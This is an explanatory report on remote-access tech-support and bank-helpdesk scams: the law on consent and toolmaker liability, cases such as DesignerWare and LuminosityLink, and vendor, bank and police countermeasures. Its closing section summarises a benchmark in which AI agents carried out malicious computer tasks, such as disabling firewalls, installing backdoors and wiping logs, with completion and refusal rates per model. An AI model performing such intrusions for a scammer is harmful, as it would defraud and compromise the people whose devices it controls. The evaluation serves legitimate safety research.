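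The words "of the kind in question" matter because the House of Lords held in 1999 that permission to see some data did not extend to other data of the same sort. The case concerned an American request to extradite a man named Allison, whose alleged accomplice worked for American Express and had opened customers' accounts other than those her job allowed her to open. On that reasoning, a man who lets a stranger into his computer to fix his printer has not consented to the stranger reading his bank statements. The Act has heavier penalties for access that is a step towards another serious crime, such as theft, and for deliberately impairing a computer's operation, which would include most lockouts.

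### Permission obtained by a lie

Welles let Alex into his laptop. Neither statute has a provision on consent obtained by deception, so courts have to decide whether such consent counts.

For much of what scammers do, the answer makes little difference. Welles agreed only to have his email repaired, and nobody could read that consent as covering an $85,000 wire. Likewise, a victim who believed a program was for a single repair did not agree to let the scammer come back through it at night. The first connection is harder to judge because the victim knowingly approved it.

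An American appeals court examined a comparable lie in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004). A party to a lawsuit had sent an internet provider a subpoena that was far too broad, and the provider, believing it had to comply, gave access to private emails. The court held that the provider's consent was no defence under the Stored Communications Act, a related statute. It relied on trespass law, under which a lie invalidates consent only if it concerns the essential nature of the intrusion. Someone who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary diner is not, because the restaurant is mistaken only about a detail and still serves the meal it meant to serve.

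A caller who pretends to be Microsoft's support line closely resembles the false meter reader. The law is less clear about a company that gives its real name, runs a real cleaning program and lies only about whether the computer needs it. That company has committed fraud, but it may not have trespassed, because the customer knew which company they were letting in and it did the work it described.

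A defendant could cite *Van Buren* to argue that the victim granted access and that an improper purpose does not by itself make that access unauthorised. American courts also tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. But Van Buren's department knew who he was and meant him to have access, whereas Welles was tricked into letting in a thief. The better view is that a person who gets in by posing as Microsoft has no authorisation, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

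English courts have ruled both ways on consent outside computer law. In *R v Jones and Smith* (1976), two men took television sets from the house of Smith's father, who testified that his son was welcome there at any time. The Court of Appeal upheld their burglary convictions because they had entered knowing that they were exceeding the father's permission. In *R v Richardson* (1998), the same court quashed the assault convictions of a dentist who had treated patients while suspended, because the patients knew who she was and were mistaken only about her right to practise. A scammer could argue that a victim who believes a false job title makes the same kind of mistake. But the burglary case is the closer parallel, since the Computer Misuse Act also concerns entry without permission, and a person who had to lie to get in will struggle to claim they didn't know they lacked it.

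Prosecutors can usually avoid the question of whether consent obtained by deception is valid by charging fraud. Under the American wire fraud statute, the lie told to get money is itself the crime, and the maximum sentence is generally 20 years. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false statement for gain, whether or not the victim pays. The question of consent therefore matters most when an intruder took no money and only viewed or copied files, such as private photographs.

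### When the owner agrees and the user does not

Tech-support victims usually own the computers they let scammers into, but the people watched in the DesignerWare case were using rented computers. DesignerWare, a small Pennsylvania company, licensed a program called PC Rental Agent to rent-to-own stores, where customers rent goods and can buy them after a set number of payments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, set out its allegations in its *Complaint* (2012). By August 2011, about 1,617 stores in the United States, Canada and Australia had licensed the program, and it was on roughly 420,000 computers.

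Stores usually installed PC Rental Agent before the customer took the computer home, and the customer could not detect or remove it. While the computer was online, the software contacted DesignerWare's servers every two hours and carried out any command the store had left there. One command, which the FTC called a "kill switch" when it announced the case, disabled the computer. A store could use it if the computer was stolen or the renter fell behind on payments.

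Another command turned on an add-on called Detective Mode. It could record keystrokes, capture the screen and take photographs with the webcam, sending the results every two minutes for an hour, or for as long as the store liked. The data included bank passwords, medical records and one user's discussions of defence strategy in a lawsuit. Some webcam photographs showed children, and others showed couples having sex. Detective Mode could also display a false registration window for Windows or another familiar product, which users could not close until they typed in their name, address and telephone number. In a 2010 email, one of DesignerWare's owners compared the way Detective Mode worked to "many spyware/malware programs".

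The stores had agreed to all this, and they owned the computers until customers finished paying. DesignerWare recommended that stores tell renters about PC Rental Agent but did not require it, and many stores never did. It advised stores to use Detective Mode without any notice. Even a renter who had signed a clear disclosure could not have consented on behalf of a visitor who used the computer.

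DesignerWare said Detective Mode was for recovering lost or stolen computers. It also maintained that a customer who was late with a payment had "stolen" the computer, so this purpose could cover any late payer. The FTC alleged that many stores spied on late payers whom they had no reason to suspect of theft.

The FTC relied on its power to act against unfair and deceptive practices, which did not require it to show access without authorisation. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Renters could not avoid harm from a program they couldn't see. The FTC also argued that the stores had other effective ways to collect their money, such as disabling the computer. The agency accused DesignerWare of secret surveillance but treated the remote lock as an acceptable alternative. It made this argument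 in a complaint, and no court considered whether a store may disable a computer that a family depends on.

DesignerWare settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2013) runs for 20 years and has no clause against remote disabling. Its main terms deal with the other functions:

- The company may not use monitoring technology on rent-to-own computers, or supply it to stores for that purpose, even with the renter's consent.
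- It may track a computer's location only if the renter has expressly agreed at the time of rental and the user gets a clear notice immediately before each use. The agreement cannot be buried in a licence or lease.
- The notice may lapse if there is good reason to believe that the computer has been stolen and someone has filed a police report.
- It may not use false prompts to gather information from consumers through any product, for rental computers or otherwise.

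The tracking rule requires the renter's consent and a warning to whoever uses the computer, so a teenager who borrows it has some protection from tracking that a parent agreed to. Requiring a police report also prevents a store that is owed money from deciding for itself what counts as "stolen".

Jon Albert, an Illinois businessman, objected to the draft order because he thought it would stop stores from recovering stolen computers. He leased laptops for his staff from a rent-to-own store and had told them about the monitoring software. The FTC (2013) replied that location tracking was enough to recover stolen computers, and that Albert had not considered what the store's employees might learn about his own business and customers. The ban does not extend to employers who monitor their own laptops or to parents who monitor their children, so the same keystroke recorder can be forbidden on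 a rented family computer and allowed on a laptop the employer owns.

### When the maker of the tool is liable

The FTC also charged DesignerWare with giving stores the means to break the law. Prosecutors and regulators have made a similar accusation against programmers who wrote remote-access tools and sold them cheaply online. These tools are known as RATs, which sellers use to mean "remote administration tools" and investigators use to mean "remote access trojans".

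| Tool | Reported scale | Action against the maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoCore | Attacks on tens of thousands of computers | US prosecution for aiding and abetting intrusions | Guilty plea in 2017, then 33 months in prison |
| LuminosityLink | More than 6,000 buyers at $39.99 | US prosecution for conspiracy to access computers without authorisation, and other offences | Guilty plea in 2018, then 30 months in prison |
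| Imminent Monitor | More than 14,500 buyers in 128 countries, at about 35 Australian dollars | Australian prosecution on six charges | Charges announced in July 2022 |
| Orcus | An estimated thousands of infected computers | Penalties under Canada's anti-spam law, and separate criminal charges | 115,000 Canadian dollars in penalties in 2019 |

The LuminosityLink case has the fullest record of a maker's intent, because Colton Grubbs, who made the program, signed a detailed plea agreement with the Justice Department. He had told the public the program was a legitimate tool for system administrators, but he admitted knowing that many customers were using it on people without their consent.

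Grubbs's marketing was part of the evidence. He sold the program on his own website and in the hacking-tools area of a public forum, and he emphasised features that would be useful against a victim. Some of these also appear in legitimate products. IT departments install programs without notifying users, and support staff view and transfer files. But Grubbs also advertised the ability to steal website passwords, which an administrator is unlikely to need, as well as to earn virtual currency using a victim's electricity, attack other computers, and stop security software from removing the program.

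Grubbs's customer support was even more damaging, because he answered private messages about how to control victims' computers without detection. A seller who answers such questions can't say he didn't know what the buyer was doing, though he can dismiss an advertisement as bravado and defend almost any single feature. Grubbs also organised at least 19 volunteers to help other customers, knowing that many of those customers wanted help with intrusions. When he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he removed his hard drives and hid a phone and a debit card, which led to a separate count. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* reports the sentence.

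Taylor Huddleston, the maker of NanoCore, admitted in his guilty plea that he had intended his products for malicious use. He had at first seemed to have a better defence, because he had used his licensing system, Net Seal, against "crooks and pirates", according to an account by the journalist Kevin Poulsen quoted on the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Prosecutors saw Net Seal as a service to criminals. Huddleston had provided it to Zachary Shames, a student who sold a keystroke recorder to hackers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, Net Seal helped Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who used it to infect 16,000 computers.

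Both Americans pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the claim that the buyer is responsible for how a dual-use tool is used. In exchange for Grubbs's plea, prosecutors agreed to drop seven of the ten counts against him. Still, his admissions concern specific messages and advertisements, which makes them stronger evidence than an apology alone.

John Revesz, the maker of Orcus, maintained that it was an administration tool and that he wasn't responsible for what licensed customers did with it (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2019), concluded that it was malware. It penalised Revesz and his partner, Vincent Griebel, for developing, selling and promoting Orcus, and Revesz alone for running an internet address service that hackers allegedly used to communicate with infected machines. The lawyers Kratz and Burns, in a commentary on the case, mention a post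 in which Revesz boasted that Orcus could recover a victim's passwords, and the word "victim" is hard to reconcile with his claim that Orcus was an administration tool.

The Canadian action required less proof than the American ones. Canadian law prohibits installing a program on someone else's computer without consent in the course of commercial activity, or helping others to do so. The regulator issues notices based on allegations, and recipients have 30 days to challenge them. Canadian police brought separate criminal charges against Revesz.

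The evidence in the Imminent Monitor case is still only alleged. The Australian Federal Police (AFP, 2022) accused a man of creating the program at 15 and advertising it on a forum for hackers. They also said that of 98 Australians who bought it through PayPal, 14 were named on domestic violence orders. This would count against the maker only if he knew about these customers or others like them. The police added that buying the program was not unlawful, but that installing it on someone's computer without their consent was a crime.

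A more recent American case used a law aimed at the product itself. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, Bryan Fleming sold pcTattletale, a surveillance program he marketed as a way to catch unfaithful partners. In January 2026 he pleaded guilty under a statute that prohibits making or selling a device while knowing that it will be used primarily to intercept communications secretly. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* reported that he openly advertised the program for spying on adults and helped customers use it that way, and that his lawyer said he did not know this was illegal until his arrest. The judge sentenced him to a $5,000 fine and supervised release. CyberScoop noted that it was the first conviction of its kind since 2014, so the law has hardly been a regular check on this trade.

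Makers of mainstream products also know that some of their users are criminals. *Russian national facing 20 years for malware campaign that infected 80,000 freelancers* (Greig, 2026) describes a man whom American prosecutors accuse of spreading malware that took over computers by exploiting a weakness in TeamViewer, a well-known remote-access product. The charges are against the alleged intruder, who has not yet stood trial. Knowing that some customers abuse a product is very different from coaching one of them through it, and aiding and abetting in American law requires an intention to help the crime succeed.

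Britain has a potentially wider offence. Under the Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used in an intrusion. Read literally, this could cover an honest vendor with so many customers that some are likely to misuse the tool. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales reduces that risk by listing factors to consider, including whether the maker designed the tool for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully.

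### Calls that the victim makes

None of these cases against toolmakers would have helped Welles, because tech-support scammers mostly use products whose makers have done nothing wrong. The FTC also regulates the sales call itself. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits lies about what the seller is offering, requires certain disclosures, and bars some payment methods that are hard to reverse. For years, however, the rule largely exempted calls that consumers made in response to advertisements. This exemption made sense for someone calling a shop about a sofa, but it also covered calls to the number on a false virus warning.

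The FTC removed that exemption for technical support in November 2024, and the change took effect in January 2025. The rule now applies when a consumer calls a tech-support seller in response to an advertisement or an offer sent by mail or email. It covers services, software and plans that a company markets to repair a device or improve its performance or security. The new definition excludes repairers who take physical possession of the device, so the change does not affect a customer who takes a laptop to a repair shop.

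Lying to a caller about a virus was already unlawful as a deceptive practice, but the change expands what the FTC can recover. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could no longer use its customary route to obtain refunds for consumers directly from a federal court. When a seller breaks the telemarketing rule, the FTC can seek refunds by another route, and the seller can also face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

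A call centre abroad that already ignores criminal law is unlikely to comply with the FTC's telemarketing rule. The rule is more likely to affect the call centre's suppliers in the United States, because it also prohibits giving a telemarketer substantial help while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is violating its main prohibitions. A business that routes calls from virus pop-ups could therefore be liable. Banks and telephone carriers are largely outside the FTC's jurisdiction, even though the money and the calls pass through them.

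## What has been done to stop abuse of remote-access software, and has it worked?

Software vendors, phone makers, banks, employers and an internet provider have tried to stop remote takeover at the points they control. Several measures have disrupted particular scams, but criminals have usually found another product or another way in. The best data over several years come from *Fenomeenbeeld online fraude*, a Dutch national police study. Recorded tech-support cases in the Netherlands fell from 2,854 in 2021 to 545 in 2023. Over the same period, cases in which callers posed as bank staff, often using the same kind of software, rose from 5,788 to 6,970.

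### Quick Assist's warnings and blocked connections

In April 2024 Microsoft saw a ransomware group it calls Storm-1811 posing as IT support and persuading people to give it access to their computers through Quick Assist. Microsoft advised organisations that didn't use the tool to block or uninstall it, and said it was working on warnings for everyone else. Windows users now see a message about tech-support scams before they share their screen, and have to tick a box acknowledging the risk.

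Quick Assist also ends some sessions even if the user suspects nothing. Microsoft collects signals about each connection, uses machine learning to look for signs of fraud, and stops the session if the signals point to a scam. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it was blocking an average of 4,415 suspicious connection attempts a day, or 5.46% of attempts worldwide. These figures imply a total of about 81,000 attempts a day, of which roughly 76,000 were not blocked.

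The number of blocked attempts doesn't measure how many frauds were prevented. If Quick Assist stopped a scammer three times and he then took the victim's money using a different program, Microsoft would still count three blocks. Some blocked connections may also be innocent, because Microsoft's grounds for suspicion include "unverified connections" as well as links to known criminals. But a single block might make someone hang up and call their bank.

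The figure is even less informative about the scams Microsoft misses. If only one in a thousand of the remaining connections were fraudulent, about 76 fraudulent connections would still get through each day. To estimate the benefit of blocking, Microsoft would need to know what happened to people after a block, including whether they lost money through another product.

The warning has a different weakness. The scammer is usually on the phone with the victim when it appears and can explain it away. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Teams and Quick Assist helpdesk impersonation attacks are rising, Microsoft warns* (2026) describes Microsoft research that found the method still worked in 2026. A stranger contacts an employee through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling program, claims to be from support, and relies on the employee to ignore the warnings and approve the session. Employees also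 approved sessions in the cases that Huntress investigated in February 2026.

These cases prove that some people click past the warning, but not that most do. When someone reads the warning and closes the window, there is no incident for a security company to investigate. Microsoft could settle this by publishing how many people abandon a session at the warning and how many of those who continue later report fraud.

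Attackers can also use a channel that has no warning yet. Field Effect's *Quick, you need assistance* describes a campaign in which attackers called employees through Teams. Teams already flagged chat messages from suspicious outside organisations, but Microsoft was not due to add a similar warning for voice calls until February 2026.

### AnyDesk's bans on call centres

AnyDesk, a German company whose remote-access product scammers often use, has tried to ban the scammers themselves. In May 2023 it announced a taskforce with "scam baiters", people who pose as victims to waste scammers' time and expose them (AnyDesk, 2023). The baiters help AnyDesk identify scam call centres, which it then bans. The company said it had already shut down several call centres this way, cutting their connections to thousands of devices.

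Unlike a warning, a ban on a whole call centre can protect people who don't know they are in danger, including earlier victims whose computers still accept connections from it. But the protection covers only AnyDesk's product. Jim Browning, one of the baiters, said in the announcement that the scammers "will switch to other remote access solutions" and urged other vendors to join.

AnyDesk had begun exploring a partnership with Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, on a shared list of identifiers, so that if one vendor caught a call centre, the others could refuse it too. This would address the weakness Browning described, though a call centre could still open new accounts on new machines. The announcement, a press release, gave no estimate of how much fraud the bans had prevented or how soon the banned groups resumed work.

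### ScreenConnect's new certificates

In 2025, ConnectWise had to fix a weakness in the code signing of ScreenConnect, its remote-access product, which many managed service providers use. A code signature should reveal any tampering, but SC Media's *ConnectWise code signing certificates to be rotated* reported that ScreenConnect's installer stored its configuration data in an area the signature did not cover. Someone could therefore change settings, such as which server the program contacts, without invalidating ConnectWise's signature.

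According to ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect Certificate Updates* (2025), a certificate authority revoked one of the company's certificates on 3 June. In mid-June ConnectWise moved the configuration data into separate files, which the new installer checks. By 7 July customers who ran ScreenConnect on their own servers had to sign their copies with their own certificates, and the company had restricted some of the ways they could customise the program. It continued to sign the program for cloud customers. ConnectWise said it had found no vulnerabilities in the underlying code.

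The change makes some abuse easier to trace, because a copy from a privately run server now carries the operator's certificate. Altered copies are also harder to pass off as ConnectWise's own. The change doesn't help a victim who installs a properly signed copy on a caller's instructions.

Honest customers paid for part of this fix. In *OnPrem Signing Certificate*, a thread on ConnectWise's customer forum, a customer named Andrew found that certificates cost several hundred dollars a year. Microsoft offered a cheaper service at a few dollars a month, but only to businesses in the United States and Canada. Another customer in the thread planned to switch to a different product within 30 days. Unhappy customers are more likely to post on such forums, so we can't tell from these complaints how many customers minded the costs.

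Going back to an older version was not much help. In *What was the then current stable when Connectwise ran into the certificate*, a user called eNet considered it after clients complained. Another user, Erik van Putten, replied that most antivirus programs would remove the old version because its certificate was no longer valid. That is a nuisance for a small IT firm, but it should also catch old copies that criminals had altered.

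A further update in March 2026 dealt with break-ins, a separate problem from deceived users. ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect™ 26.1 Security Hardening* (2026) gave the update the company's highest priority and recommended installing it within days. Cloud customers had to do nothing. Customers with their own servers had to upgrade, after renewing their licence if it had lapsed, and their servers remained exposed until they did.

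### Android's checks during a phone call

Because scammers usually stay on the line, Google has designed several Android protections to work during calls. If the owner is talking to a number that is not in their contacts, Android blocks or warns against steps that would weaken the phone's security. PhoneArena's *Android rolls out several in-call protections to stop scammers in their tracks* lists turning off Google's malware scanner, installing an unknown app from outside the official store, and giving an app special permissions.

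The most important of these permissions is accessibility access, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons for people who have difficulty doing so. A scammer can use it to operate the phone. Android Authority notes that the checks do not apply to calls with saved contacts, so a daughter can still talk her father through a repair if he has saved her number.

Google first tested a related protection for banking apps in Britain in 2025, with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. If a customer opens one of these banks' apps while sharing the screen on a call with an unknown number, the phone shows a warning and a button that ends both the call and the sharing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a version that also makes the customer wait 30 seconds before continuing, which is meant to weaken the urgency a scammer has created.

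Google says the British trial helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It then extended the protection to most major British banks and ran trials in Brazil, India and, from December 2025, the United States. The British result is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the warning and carried on. Some of those who hung up might also have done so without it. A trial that gave the warning to a random half of customers and compared losses between the two groups would address both problems.

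The protection also works only if the call, the screen sharing and the banking app are all on one Android phone. It would not have helped David Welles, who had a laptop and an iPhone, and it would not help someone who talks on a landline while banking on a computer.

Google's Scam Detection analyzes calls for speech patterns common in fraud, and does so on the device to protect privacy. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes how Majik B., an IT professional in California, took a convincing call that seemed to come from his bank. A Scam Detection warning made him pause, and he hung up and checked his account. Google chose this single example, but it shows that a warning can make someone pause during a persuasive call. Google leaves the feature off by default, so people who have never heard of it don't get these warnings.

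Some newer measures rely less on the person on the phone to spot the fraud. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a feature that checks calls appearing to come from a participating bank against the bank's app, and ends the call if the bank isn't really calling. Revolut, Itaú and Nubank were to be the first to use it. The feature is meant for calls like the one Welles received the morning after the theft, when a criminal rang him with Citi's private bank on the caller ID. It would not have stopped the first call, because Welles dialled that number himself.

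With Android 17, Google is also removing accessibility access, instead of just warning about it, for every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. The change applies only to people who turn on a stricter setting called Advanced Protection. Legitimate remote-support apps would also lose any function that relies on this access, which may be why Google has not imposed the rule on everyone.

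### Banks that look for a remote controller

Banks can intervene when a scammer with remote access tries to steal money. Santander UK first showed customers a warning when it detected screen-sharing technology on their device. FF News reported that the bank later made its mobile app blur automatically to hide personal information. Chris Ainsley, its head of fraud strategy, explained that criminals "will talk their way into accessing a customer's personal information" despite specific warnings. This is one bank's judgement and not a measured result, but the bank could see how its customers responded.

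Blurring protects only what is on the screen. A customer who trusts the caller can still read a code aloud.

Detection is harder on a bank's website, which cannot inspect the customer's computer as freely as an app can inspect a phone. Some banks look at behaviour instead. NAB's *For your eyes only* mentions that the Australian bank uses technology from BioCatch, which analyses how people type, move the pointer and navigate a page. If a customer's pointer suddenly moves in an unfamiliar way, someone else may be in control, but the customer may also have a new mouse, a disability, or a legitimate remote connection to an office computer. Stopping every unusual session would block many honest payments, so banks have to accept missing some fraud.

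Dutch banks have put limits on the payment itself. In a typical case, the scammer blanked the victim's screen, raised the daily transfer limit, moved savings into the current account and prepared several payments. The four largest banks have since lowered the standard daily limit and added a delay before a higher limit takes effect. A scammer who gets through every other check can then take only what the existing limit allows during the call. However, a customer who needs to pay a builder a large sum today may have to wait. Banks don't have to adopt these measures, and the Dutch police note that each bank weighs convenience against security for itself.

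Since April 2024, one of the large Dutch banks has also let customers check whether a caller really works for it. The *Anti-Fraud Guide* from the Dutch bank bunq offers a simpler rule: its staff never use services such as AnyDesk, so anyone who asks for such a program in the bank's name is lying. Both measures give customers a quick answer, but only if they already doubt the caller.

### Approved software, temporary access and the ten-device rule

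Organisations can enforce controls that a household can't. The 2023 guide by CISA and its partners recommends that they keep a list of approved remote-access programs and use technical controls to block all others, including those that need no installation. An employee who believes a caller's story then can't start the program the caller wants.

A list of approved software works badly if it ignores who controls each copy. If a company uses ScreenConnect and allows any genuine copy to run, an intruder's copy that connects to the intruder's server may run too. The company also has to check which server each copy contacts and compare the installed copies with its own records.

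The guide recommends giving technicians access only when they need it and removing it afterwards. If a contractor's account can control a client's computers only for two hours on Tuesday, a criminal who steals the password on Wednesday can do much less with it. The tradeoff is that technicians lose some of the convenience of unattended access.

Logs help investigators find a remote-access program that ran at an odd hour or on a computer where it didn't belong. They help stop abuse only if someone reads them or sets up alerts.

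The guide also suggests a safeguard against intruders who try to use RMM software on many machines at once. If an account sends commands to 10 or more devices within an hour, the system should make its user authenticate again, for example with a second factor. This would delay a technician sending an urgent update to 5,000 laptops by perhaps a minute, but it would stop an intruder who had only a stolen password or control of a session that somebody left open.

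This rule limits the speed and size of an attack, so it misses small or slow ones. In one organisation that Huntress investigated, the intruders spread to nine more computers in eleven hours, so they would not have reached ten devices in an hour even if they had used RMM commands throughout. The rule would also miss a criminal who takes over a single device to steal one person's savings.

Quick Assist needs separate attention because it comes with Windows. *Slamming the Door on Quick Assist Tech Support Scams and Abuse*, from the security firm TrustedSec, draws on recent investigations and recommends removing Quick Assist where staff do not need it and setting an alert for any attempt to reinstall it. Companies that want a Microsoft support tool can use Remote Help, a safer replacement that requires both people to sign in. TrustedSec warns that blocking Quick Assist's network traffic can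 also interfere with Remote Help.

TrustedSec also recommends that companies agree on how real IT staff will identify themselves, and test employees with practice calls. But it advises them not to "rely on users to always make the right call". That seems right, because attackers often create the problem they offer to fix. The investigations don't show how many attacks these controls have prevented, because companies usually call in a security firm when the controls have failed or were never in place.

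### TalkTalk's block on TeamViewer

In March 2017 the British internet provider TalkTalk blocked TeamViewer across its network. Criminals had obtained TalkTalk customers' personal details and used them to pose as the company's support staff, often connecting to customers' computers through TeamViewer. TalkTalk told The Register that it wanted to protect customers from phishing and scams (*TalkTalk blocks TeamViewer*, 2017).

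TalkTalk had not warned legitimate TeamViewer users about the block. Naked Security's *Questions linger after ISP blocks TeamViewer over fraud fears* (2017) quotes one customer who called it a "nightmare for work". ISPreview's *ISP TalkTalk Blocks Teamviewer VPN Service Over Scammer Fears* (2017) reports that some customers spent hours troubleshooting, and that one said TalkTalk's support staff kept telling them to restart their routers. TeamViewer still worked over mobile networks and some business connections, which must have made the cause harder to guess.

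Access returned within about a day. The block also raised a legal question, because Britain's net-neutrality rules generally prohibited internet providers from cutting off lawful services. The rules made an exception for threats to network security, but it was doubtful that an ordinary support tool qualified.

TalkTalk blocked TeamViewer again in December, but this time customers could ask the company to lift the block, according to ISPreview's *UK ISP TalkTalk Blocks Popular Internet VPN Tool TeamViewer AGAIN* (2017). Some said that asking did not work, and TalkTalk did not expect to let customers remove the block themselves until early 2018. An optional block is easier to justify than a total ban, since most customers never need remote support. A scammer could try to talk a victim through the request, but the victim would have to speak to TalkTalk's staff first.

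Neither attempt shows whether blocking reduces fraud, because TalkTalk didn't publish fraud losses from before and after the blocks, and the first block was too short to affect losses much. ISPreview pointed out that scammers could switch products as easily as anyone else. The problems blocking caused for honest users are much better documented than any benefit.

### Where Dutch scammers went

Dutch prosecutors and police tried a broader approach from 2018. Their coalition, later known as the Rotterdam Initiative, included banks, telephone companies, Microsoft and TeamViewer. The suspects were mostly in India and hard to prosecute, so the partners looked for ways to obstruct each step of the scam. They took about 200 telephone numbers out of service. According to a film released by the Openbaar Ministerie (2021), the Dutch prosecution service, TeamViewer made users of its free version wait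 24 hours before using it, and prevented black screens in certain circumstances.

The delay is clever because a scammer can't easily keep someone on the phone for a day, while many honest users can wait. But it also rules out urgent help from a relative who hasn't set up the program in advance.

In March 2021 the prosecution service announced that annual losses had fallen by 59% since 2017. The project team's final report lists losses of €4.96 million in 2017 and €2.05 million in 2020. Later police figures cast some doubt on this success.

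| Year | Tech-support cases | Tech-support losses | Bank-helpdesk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,807 | €2.6 million | 16 |
| 2020 | 2,116 | €2.0 million | 1,446 |
| 2021 | 2,854 | €4.7 million | 5,788 |
| 2022 | 1,607 | €2.1 million | 7,458 |
| 2023 | 545 | €0.2 million | 6,970 |

In 2021 tech-support losses rose almost to their 2017 level. The police found that the coalition's measures worked at first, but criminals then got around them by using other remote-access products or by getting victims to call them. Until 2019 scammers called most of their victims. By the end of that year, victims who looked for help and found a false number were temporarily the largest group.

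Losses then fell by more than 95% in two years. The police credit joint work by public bodies and companies. This is plausible, but the coalition's agreement had ended by early 2021, before the steepest fall, although some of its measures stayed in place and others spread to new programmes. Criminals may also have found the Netherlands less profitable, or moved to other frauds and other countries. Without a comparison to a similar country that took no action, we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the fall.

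The last column shows what happened in the meantime. In bank-helpdesk fraud, a caller posing as bank staff claims that the victim's money is in danger and has to be moved. At first victims made the transfers themselves. From 2020 criminals increasingly made them through remote-access software, which was used in about 67% of recorded cases in 2022. An internal study by one police unit found that criminals stole twice as much on average when they used it.

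The suspects in the Dutch bank cases appear to be a different group from the tech-support scammers. Tech-support callers mostly spoke English and seemed to work from India, while two-thirds of the Dutch suspects were under 30, and some gangs sent people to victims' homes. The Dutch gangs probably took up a technique that the tech-support scammers had shown to work, and measures against the Indian call centres could not have prevented that.

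Criminals also seem to have changed which product they use. TeamViewer was the brand people in Britain most often reported to the consumer organisation Which?, according to its guide *Remote access scams* (2020). In the Dutch bank cases of 2022, criminals usually used AnyDesk. These reports cover different countries and frauds, so they don't prove that TeamViewer's restrictions made criminals switch to AnyDesk. But they fit the Dutch police's account of criminals turning to other products, and Browning's prediction that the same would happen to AnyDesk.

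Losses from bank-helpdesk fraud fell from more than €50 million in 2022 to €33.7 million in 2023, although the number of cases fell by only about 7%. Lower transfer limits would produce this pattern, because they reduce what a criminal can take from each victim without preventing the call. In Security Management's *Financiële schade door bankhelpdeskfraude afgenomen*, a police official attributes the improvement partly to arrests and public information, as well as to the banks. But criminals also adapted by collecting bank cards in person, which controls on remote-access software cannot stop. The share of cases in which someone came to the victim's door for the card rose from 19% in 2021 to 46% in 2023.

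By 2025, fake helpdesk calls were the most reported scam at the Netherlands' national fraud helpline. According to DutchNews' *Fraud reports surge as scammers pose as helpdesks and tradesmen* (2025), the helpline received 44,500 reports of all kinds of fraud in the first half of the year, up from 29,826 a year earlier. The helpdesk category includes both fake IT support and fake bank staff, so the figures can't show whether the old tech-support scam has returned or the newer bank version has kept growing.

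## Could an AI agent do the work of the scam operator?

"Alex", the man who helped take $85,000 from David Welles, had to keep Welles talking, operate the laptop and the bank account, and deal with obstacles such as Citi's security checks, all at once. An AI agent in his place would have to do the same. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. They have strong evidence that agents can operate a computer for harmful ends, mixed evidence that they can persuade people, and little evidence about how they cope when a victim or a bank does something unexpected. No published study appears to have tested all three abilities together on another person's device.

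### Harmful tasks on a test computer

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models would and could carry out openly malicious instructions on a computer. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks. The 52 that matter for remote takeover require the agent to act on the machine, for example by disabling its firewall, installing a backdoor (a hidden way back in) or wiping its logs. The other 52 are harmful requests that a chatbot could answer in text, such as writing a fake news story.

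For each task, the researchers restored a virtual Linux computer to a saved state, gave the agent an instruction and the administrator password, and allowed it up to 15 steps. A program then inspected the machine, so an agent that reported disabling the firewall got no credit if the firewall was still running. Each model had one attempt per task.

The models worked either through typed commands, reading and writing text in a terminal, or through screen control, viewing screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard as a person controlling a computer remotely does. The last column of the table covers attempts that were neither completed nor refused.

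| Model | Typed commands: completed | Typed commands: refused | Screen control: completed | Screen control: refused | Screen control: failed without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 2% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85% | 0% | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 81% | 2% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 10% | 17% | 23% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 31% | 54% | 23% | 23% |
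| GPT-4o | 58% | 29% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54% | 44% | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 37% | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 56% | 21% | 60% | 19% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the tasks with typed commands and refused one of the 52. GPT-5 refused most often but still completed 42%.

Refusal rates alone would be misleading. With screen control, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Mistral Large 2 refused any tasks, but Gemini completed 88% of them and Mistral 13%. GPT-4o refused only 12% and completed none, because it couldn't work the screen well enough. Agents with screen control often got lost. When told to disable the firewall, some opened a web browser or an office program and got stuck clicking inside it.

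A model may also refuse a task it can do. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the tasks with the same structure and difficulty, it stopped refusing and its completion rate rose from 60% to 83%, so it could do many of the tasks it had declined. Clumsiness is poor protection because the next model may be less clumsy. With screen control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 17% of the harmful tasks and its successor completed 54%.

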